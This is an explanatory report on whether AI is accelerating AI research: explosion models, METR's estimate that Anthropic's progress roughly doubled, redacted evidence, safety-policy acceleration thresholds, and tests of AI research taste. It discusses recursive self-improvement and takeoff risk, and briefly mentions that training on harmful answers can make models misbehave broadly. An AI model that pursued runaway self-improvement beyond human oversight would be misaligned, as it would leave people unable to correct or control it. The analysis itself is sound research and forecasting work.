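In the basic model, an improvement makes the AI researchers more productive at once, but in reality each round of the loop takes time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord examined how this delay, called the generation time, affects an explosion.

Ord first showed that even without a delay, growth can be faster than exponential and still never reach infinity. In the basic model, the growth of A is proportional to a power of A, and any power above 1 gives a singularity. If growth is instead proportional to A × log(A), A grows doubly exponentially but is always finite. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of AI researchers increased. Without a delay, only a narrow range of equations gives growth that is faster than exponential but always finite.

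Ord proved that a singularity requires improvements to eventually pass every limit and rounds of improvement to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Bigger improvements in each round can't compensate for rounds that shorten too slowly. If every round takes at least some minimum time, a singularity is impossible because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period.

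For example, suppose that the first generation takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. If the *n*th generation instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total is finite, about a century, so a singularity is possible. But the first thousand generations take about 7.5 years in the first case and 7.3 years in the second, so nobody living through the first seven years would notice the difference.

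A minimum generation time matters much more in practice. The time varies widely between loops. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and rewriting the software through which a model uses its tools takes seconds. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Each of the longer loops will probably have a minimum duration. The AI Futures Model now includes one such minimum, the time a company needs to train a new model.

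Ord thinks one plausible outcome is an explosion in several phases. At first, human research produces exponential growth. As AI takes over the research, each generation takes less time and the growth rate rises. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again but much faster, and it eventually levels off as the remaining improvements run out. If the minimum were three months and each generation doubled the quality of the software, the software would improve 16-fold every year during the fast phase, without reaching a singularity.

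Ord makes the same point about a simple speed-up. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring ten years of progress. This would be dangerous even if the growth rate never rose again. The absence of a singularity is therefore a poor reason to expect a slow takeoff.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Above 1 the outbreak grows, and below 1 it dies out. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev defined a similar number for AI research:

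reproduction number = (potential gain × share that gets through) / increase in difficulty.

The potential gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The share that gets through is the part of this gain left after delays in review, failed tests and other obstacles. The last term is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could make later research 6% more productive, half of this gain gets through, and further progress becomes 2% harder. The reproduction number is then 3% / 2%, or 1.5. If only a quarter of the gain gets through, it is 0.75.

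People can remain part of this loop. A company may lose little of the potential gain if its staff quickly check and adopt AI's ideas, while a fully autonomous system may lose most of it if its ideas keep failing tests. Adding researchers or chips speeds up progress but, in the simplest version of the model, doesn't change the reproduction number, so fast progress doesn't prove that the loop has crossed the threshold.

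Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. The capability scale runs from 0 (today) to 1 (the limit of current research methods), with human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Each improvement takes six months to affect later research. The peak reproduction numbers below are calculated from the model's formula.

| Scenario | Peak reproduction number | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
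|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Weak feedback, always below the threshold | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Just above the threshold for a time | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong feedback | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong feedback | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. Burtsev chose 24 years to match older expert surveys and picked the feedback strengths to produce different kinds of growth. Comparing the rows still shows that even the weak feedback brings human-level AI forward by almost three years and superintelligence by about 22.

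In the middle scenario, the reproduction number is above 1 only between about 0.11 and 0.30 on the capability scale. It falls below 1 long before human-level AI and stays there. The gap between human-level AI and superintelligence still shrinks from 72 years to about 12, because the feedback helps even below the threshold and the progress made above it isn't lost. There is no obvious takeoff at the crossing, and anyone who waited for human-level AI before looking for the crossing would be too late.

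The delay also limits how fast gains can grow above the threshold. Each trip round the loop multiplies a gain by at most the reproduction number, however many chips and researchers a company adds. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month delay, a gain can at most double every six months. Faster growth requires a shorter delay or stronger feedback.

A loop can also weaken because AI improves only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". If training consists of two equally costly processes and AI can improve only one, cutting that one's cost to nothing only doubles the efficiency of training. Code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast. Easy improvements might push the loop above the threshold for a while without taking AI anywhere near superintelligence.

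### Is the loop strong enough now?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of other technologies, but not to explode into superintelligence soon. He also wrote that he could well be wrong and called for better data.

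Naam refers to Cunningham and colleagues' model of the loop's strength, which multiplies r by the gain in AI ability from better software and by the gain in research from more able AI. They set r at 1. From studies of how ability rises with computing power, they inferred that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to an AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points also double research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point.

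There are two ways to estimate the actual figure. The direct way uses the uplift that engineers report. Cunningham and colleagues used it to estimate an uplift of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, which implies that doubling software efficiency makes research about 50% more productive. On this estimate, the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to cross the threshold, and its estimated strength has been rising.

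The indirect way is to estimate the effect from spending. If a company spends its money efficiently and 10% of its research budget goes to running AI, then 1% more AI labour should raise research output by about 0.1%. Older data suggest that one more point on the index is worth as much as running 15–30% more copies of the AI. A point would therefore raise research productivity by only 1.5–3%, compared with the 15% required. This makes the loop 5 to 10 times too weak, the same range as Naam's. But the 10% is an assumption, because no company has published this share.

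The indirect estimate depends heavily on that share. If companies spent half of their research budgets on running AI, the loop would fall short of the threshold by a factor of between one and two. Reaching the threshold might take nearly the whole budget if each added point of AI ability were worth only 15% more copies. This supports Naam's doubts about autonomous research, because companies would also have to pay for experiments. But much of the loop's present weakness may reflect how little companies were spending on AI researchers, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase in internal use suggests that this spending is rising fast.

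The value placed on a more able AI is another weak point. The 15–30% estimate combines separate studies of different tasks and older models. It assumes that some number of worse researchers can replace one better researcher. If some discoveries are beyond any number of weaker AI systems, ability is worth much more than the estimate implies.

The result also depends on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues collected, r would be about 2.1 instead of 1. Naam's range would shrink to between 2.4 and 4.8, and the direct estimate would already be above the threshold. With the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, the loop would be much further below the threshold.

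Engineers' reports probably overstate the loop's strength, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and coding is only part of research. The spending method probably understates it, because budgets lag behind when a technology improves this quickly. The September evidence suggests that the loop was below the threshold, but probably by less than a factor of 5. In July, two of the economists behind the model wrote for METR (2026) that its calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

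METR's November estimate that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before is evidence against Naam's view that there was no sign of acceleration. It doesn't directly refute the claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because a large increase in AI's help can double the speed of progress while the reproduction number remains below 1. To show that the loop has crossed the threshold, researchers would have to find that each further gain in AI ability increases research productivity by more than enough to produce the next gain.

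### A milestone or a property of the loop?

The decisive threshold depends on the whole feedback loop, not just on how able the AI is. Two companies with equally able AI could be on opposite sides of it because one has more chips for experiments, tests new ideas faster or spends more of its budget on AI researchers. A company could also cross the threshold and later fall back below it, even though its AI was better than ever, because the easy discoveries had run out.

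Milestones still matter because AI's abilities affect the strength of the loop. An AI that can do all the coding leaves fewer tasks to people, and one with better judgement learns more from each experiment. But an automated coder might leave the loop well below the threshold of 1 if chips were the main constraint. An AI that still needed help with some of its code might push the loop above the threshold if it were cheap to run and useful enough in the rest of research. The equations don't require an AI to match the best human at every part of a job before the loop crosses the threshold.

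The feedback loop has to cross the threshold only if the explosion is to keep accelerating without more chips or people. The supply of chips is growing about threefold a year, so companies don't need a self-sustaining loop to make very rapid progress. A loop that stays below the threshold, or goes above it briefly, could still bring superintelligence much earlier. The result would count as an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense if AI's help caused most of the rapid progress.

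Crossing the threshold also doesn't guarantee superintelligence. The loop needs only the abilities that improve AI research, and these could improve much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this might happen if AI became superhuman at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, but lacked the data to learn other kinds of work. Ord adds that unlimited computing efficiency might not help much with tasks whose answers can't be marked reliably.

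It will also be hard to tell from progress alone whether an explosion has begun. Ord shows that even an alarming pattern, such as growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, would not lead to a singularity if it continued. Close to the threshold, small measurement errors reverse the prediction of whether a singularity will follow. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which would show how quickly gains can feed back through the loop even if nobody agreed on which milestone AI had reached.

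## Has AI sped up AI research before the predicted stages were reached?

AI has probably sped up AI research considerably at Anthropic, even though people there still direct the work. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the difference. The evidence from other companies is harder to interpret, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

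### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code, and figures for spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They did not try the unreleased models themselves, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

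The most concrete result comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that the AI Futures Project also uses. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The true uncertainty is larger than that interval, which allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models to include (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The result also depends on how much harder the difficult tasks are than the easy ones. If the hardest tasks are only slightly harder than those just below them, a model that solves them has advanced less than one would infer from its score. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

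The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Lorica (2026) listed these weaknesses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* but still considered the central finding significant.

A single jump in ability can also look like a faster trend. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a larger class of model, scored almost six points above the old trend line, while Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released later, scored only about one point above it. That looks more like a one-off gain than a lasting change of pace. But METR's data also covered three unreleased models that, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, finished training between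 July and October. Their scores made a lasting change more plausible, and are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

The two explanations can both be partly right. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the discussion site LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the data still fitted well if scores rose 1.63 times as fast after the jump as before it.

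Most of the METR staff on the project settled on an overall figure of about 2, partly because of evidence they could not publish. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results are relatively easy to grade. Progress on open-ended work, such as deciding which research is worth doing, could be slower.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

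More computing power, more staff or a better training method could also make scores rise faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This makes the acceleration more surprising, because something else must have grown very quickly.

One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected superhuman coders to bring this gain, among others, but here it came from AI that still worked as an assistant.

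A new training method can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, based on data from 2023 onwards. The cause appears to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Human researchers could have produced all of that acceleration by finding a better training method.

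METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff had no agreed figure. The benchmark result put progress at 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9 times that rate. If AI caused 80% of the increase, its help alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure the forecasters used in their November update. If AI caused only half, the figure would be 1.45.

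The comparison also depends on whether the earlier period was typical, and METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate was 20% higher, the new pace would be about 1.6 times normal instead of 1.9. The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has at times understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

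### Why staff reports of a twelvefold gain count for little

In October, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Both estimates came from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

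A twelvefold speedup on some tasks is consistent with a doubling for the whole company. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast, by the formula for partial automation.

People may also overestimate their gains by counting work they would never have bothered to do without AI. In a survey of AI users that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically reported working three times as fast, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the measure. METR's staff gave lower answers than other respondents, and METR suspected that even the more modest figures were too high.

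An experiment would be better evidence, but experiments have become hard to run. METR had been timing software developers on tasks with and without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most stay away, the measured speed-up will be too low. Other developers ran several AI agents at once, so it was unclear how long they spent on each task. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Because of these problems, METR believed its speed-up estimates of 1.04 to 1.2 times were too low.

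### What the redactions hide

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them relied on the removed material. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR on much of the reasoning that connects that trend to AI's help.

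METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The redactions matter most here, because outsiders cannot tell which bottlenecks METR took most seriously or why it thought Anthropic could get past them. Even if METR is right, progress could continue for a year without AI's help being strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

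Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable concern, though a company preparing to go public also has other reasons to control what people know about its research.

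Publishing everything might not have settled the matter either. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. METR also disclosed two facts that bear on its independence. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without the same conflict of interest reviewed that person's work. METR's willingness to criticise redactions could also affect its future access to companies.

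### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. They increasingly direct Claude and review its code instead of writing their own. Benzinga (2026) reported that by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production software.

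Anthropic warned that counting lines of code measures quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless concluded from the same figure in a July note that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa 2026). He assumed that the code was no more verbose than before and that each line was as useful.

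For example, suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and still does, but the researcher now produces eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else. In a standard economic model, where coding and other work matter equally and more of one can partly make up for less of the other, research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Now suppose that every project needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, so nothing can make up for a shortage of the other work. Even if coding became instant, researchers could only double their number of projects, because the other work already takes half their time. The amount of useful code could also only double. An eightfold increase in code therefore counts against such a strict bottleneck, unless much of the extra code isn't useful.

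Much of the extra code may not be useful. When code takes less effort to produce, people write programs they would once have considered a waste of time. One reader of Kwa's post objected that a team might use the extra code to test more product ideas without coming up with good ones any more often. If useful code increased fourfold instead of eightfold, the first model gives a gain of 2. If coding was only a quarter of the job to begin with, even an eightfold increase gives only 1.7. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

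### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's figures show why a large amount of AI-written code doesn't prove that progress has sped up. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company had found no significant acceleration. Its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide the AI or contribute to the work. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

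AI can speed up research even when the pace of progress stays the same. Suppose ideas had become harder to find, so that without AI, progress would have slowed to 80% of its old pace. If AI's help brought it back to 100%, the company would see no acceleration, but its research would be going 1.25 times as fast as it would without AI. The progress multiplier in staged forecasts is this ratio of speed with AI to speed without it. A trend line doesn't measure that ratio, because it compares this year with earlier years.

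This might explain why Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded much more positive a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reported that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. Progress may also have sped up since the October report. But that report relied on measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview, and more frequent releases don't necessarily mean that capabilities are improving faster.

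During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI released several years of data on this loss, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025.

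The usual scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers use more computing power, would have predicted a slowdown. If every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 10%, a loss of 2 falls to 1.8, then to 1.62, and then to about 1.46. Each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last but reduces the loss by less. For the loss to start falling faster, OpenAI must have increased its computing power much more quickly than before or found considerably better methods.

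We can't tell from the record who or what found those methods. A few major discoveries by people could have produced the same drop as thousands of small improvements by AI. A sevenfold change in the slope also doesn't mean that OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast, because a small reduction in loss might take a great deal of work at one time and very little at another. Pretraining is also only one part of building a model, so faster progress there might make little difference to some abilities. OpenAI suggested that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, which would make the current record an early stage of the change.

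### Public records of discoveries

Researchers can use public records instead of relying on company data. In an August 2026 study described in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public series of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. METR also classified the contributions of people and AI agents to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

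Counting discoveries has an advantage over counting code, because a discovery is a finished result. An increase in discoveries would mean different things in different fields. A better algorithm might make the next AI cheaper to train, but a newly found security flaw or a theorem in number theory usually would not. If discoveries increased only in fields where computers can easily check the answers, that would be evidence that AI is good at well-specified problems, but not that it had sped up AI research as a whole.

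Discovery counts can also mislead about timing and importance. A company may use a discovery privately for months before anyone publishes it, and some discoveries may never be published. A count can rise because more people are searching, and ten small discoveries may be worth less than one large one. The August study could not include some of the most important recent results because it came before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

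The speedrun comes closer to AI research, since contestants improve the training of a language model. But the model is small and the goal is fixed. Leading companies have to find methods that still work at a much larger scale, and testing those requires far more computing power.

### Why the measures disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each measure counts and what it uses for comparison:

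| Measure | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' own productivity | 12 times as high | Working without AI |
| Lines of code per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times as many | 2021–2024 |
| Fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | About 7 times as fast | 2022–2025 |
| Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models | Rising 1.9 times as fast | Before October 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's index of AI ability | Rising at a steady rate | Its own earlier trend |

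The first two results describe how people work, while the last three describe the models they produce. A large gain in people's work can lead to a much smaller gain in the models. For example, researchers at one company might write code 12 times as fast but complete only twice as many projects, because projects also involve other work. Their final model might then improve by only 50% more than it would have otherwise, because part of the improvement was always going to come from extra chips.

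An AI can help with research as soon as employees have access to it, but its contribution appears in benchmark scores only after the company trains another model. METR therefore dated each of Anthropic's models from when most employees could use it, whether or not the company released it. Someone who looked only at released models would see the change later.

The companies may also really be progressing at different rates. Anthropic might have better AI, or Google DeepMind might depend more on computing power for its progress. Neither company has published enough for outsiders to tell.

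Benchmarks are becoming less informative as fewer of their problems remain difficult for models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models and concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure. A model that scores 99% on a test has almost no room to improve its score, even if it has become much more able.

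METR's estimate is the best of this evidence, because METR compared several kinds of internal data and tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes. The estimate makes a substantial speed-up at Anthropic likely, though the factor of 2 could easily be wrong. The results from Google DeepMind are a good reason not to assume the same has happened everywhere.

### Faster research with people still in charge

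Anthropic's employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life" that this might soon change. If METR's estimate is roughly right, the pace of progress changed well before the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. Whether it also changed before the full automation of coding depends on how full automation is defined, because Claude writes most of the code but engineers still tell it what to write and check the result.

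In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. A safety test that measures only whether AI can replace a researcher would not detect that AI had made every researcher much more productive.

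The acceleration surprised many people who follow AI closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because staff at the leading companies had been warning about it for some time.

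The evidence from Anthropic weakens the claim that automated coding must come before any acceleration. It gives much less support to the idea that research could become 25 or 250 times as fast without AI that can do the whole job.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects the required speed-up.

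Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than twofold. A private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported METR's conclusion that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

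In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When METR published its findings on 5 November, staff member Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

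Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met the acceleration threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Anthropic could accept most of METR's findings and still make that distinction. METR estimates that progress became about twice as fast from all causes combined. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase, its help alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is slightly below the August report's standard of AI making research twice as fast. But the uncertainty is far larger than the gap between 1.8 and 2, so METR's figures cannot establish whether Anthropic had already met that standard.

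Companies have good reasons to act on expected progress. They can only measure an acceleration after it has been going on for some time, and by then their employees may already be using a more powerful model to build the next one. By August, Anthropic had also become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests of AI's research abilities were reaching their upper limits. A company that waited for a clear result from such tests might notice an acceleration too late.

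A threshold based on expectations has the disadvantage of depending heavily on the company's own judgement. Anthropic could have declared it met earlier, or put off the decision by forecasting slower progress. Anthropic removed forecasts, among other material, from METR's report, so outsiders know that the company expects AI to accelerate its research further, but not by how much or how soon.

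## Can AI supply the research judgement that the later stages need?

People who think some stage can't be skipped usually point to research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland's progress multiplier of 250, for example, depends on AI having far better taste than the best human researcher. In tests by several groups in 2026, AI matched or beat experts when experiments quickly returned a score, but it did much worse when it had to decide what was worth finding out.

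### Why taste is hard to train and measure

A computer can test a program within seconds, so developers can give an AI millions of coding exercises and reward the successes. But it may take months or years to see whether a research direction was worthwhile, and even then it is hard to score. A project might fail because the idea was bad, the researchers carried it out badly, or the computers of the time were too slow.

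Research judgement has no answer key, so researchers have tried several substitutes. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers gain citations. This favours work that many others can build on, but it also favours fashionable subjects. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark compares models' assessments of AI safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. Researchers often disagree about proposals, so Anthropic concentrated on cases where they agree. A model could do well on such a test by reproducing the experts' biases, and it would lose marks for favouring a good idea that most of them had dismissed.

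OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, which presents a biology benchmark, describes taste as "chains of judgment calls" about matters such as when to revise an assumption and when a result is solid enough to act on. Chains are harder to learn from than single choices because a bad final result doesn't show which call was wrong.

Still, people learn taste from a fairly small number of projects, so it must be possible to learn without an answer key. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* explains that its author had thought taste depends on long immersion in a research community and on intuitions that are hard to write down, but changed their mind after reading Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The author also says that Claude could already match or surpass people at writing code and running experiments, while taste was still clearly a human strength.

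### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI on whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), with a method they call shadow evaluation. An AI agent receives the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public. The researchers who wrote that paper then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

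The two papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether developers can split a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's weights. The other was about building a detector that warns when a model for tables of data has become inaccurate because the data have changed.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional credit for renting chips, and full access to the web. They could start helper agents and send their drafts to AI reviewers.

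Both graders clearly rejected the papers they reviewed. David Africa gave the persona paper 2 out of 6, calling its experiments "bizarre", and thought the results looked like choices made after the fact. Viet Nguyen gave the detector paper 1 out of 6. In that project, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could work, which Nguyen called "a huge leap".

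The engineering went much better. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the five-day deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. In a survey before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

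Both graders also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. They found one small result interesting. Training a model only on the *style* of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely, although training on harmful answers can.

The agents' problems began when their first ideas failed. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificially altered data. It never tried a new approach, although it had about 110 hours left before its original deadline. The detector agent's own AI reviewer kept rejecting its drafts and raised many of the objections that the human grader later made. Both agents responded to such reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting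 again. Both left more than half of their model budgets unspent and exceeded the nine-page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a data set that had changed naturally, which was an improvement, but it made many of the same mistakes. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, so it couldn't use the nearly 100 hours it had left.

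### How much two rejections can show

Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was that an agent had a 30% chance of earning at least a weak acceptance. If that was right, two independent attempts would both fail 49% of the time. Two rejections are therefore weak evidence about the success rate. The logs are better evidence, because neither paper came close to acceptance and two different models went wrong in similar ways.

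The authors knew when they graded the papers that AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approaches. One member of the core research team had co-written the original detector paper, and some of the team were known for doubting that self-improvement would soon lead to runaway superintelligence. The team disclosed this and released the reviews. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report failure, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its sweeping negative conclusion.

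More time would probably not have changed the result, since the agents didn't use the time they had, but a better model might. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research, and companies have released stronger models since.

AI-written papers can also improve while still being rejected. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave one research-reproduction task to 12 models from a three-year period. Giving credit for partial success showed that an ability that had seemed to appear suddenly had in fact improved steadily. Something similar may be happening here, because in trial runs with reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 wrote papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the graders.

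### Better than experts when there is a score

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reached a much more favourable result in *TasteVal*. Their organisation, P-Zero Research, measured *experimental* taste, the ability to design experiments and interpret the results once someone else has chosen the problem. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and an AI needs 20, the AI's multiplier is 2.

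The eight tasks included choosing data to train a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI being tested described each experiment to a separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code and reported the results, so the tested AI's own coding ability did not affect its score. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task set the standard.

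The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The multiplier of leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the faster trend continued, it would reach 10 in a little over six months. Kokotajlo and Lifland also used a factor of about 10 for the taste that separates a superhuman AI researcher from a superintelligent one, but their factor described a whole company's progress, not performance on short tasks.

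When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They presented these figures as an illustration of what would follow if their tasks reflected taste in frontier research and the trend continued.

There are good reasons to doubt both conditions. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. AI is rapidly getting faster at matching an expert's result, but it is improving on that result much more slowly. The human standard was also the best of about three people per task, well short of the best researcher in the world. And Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results.

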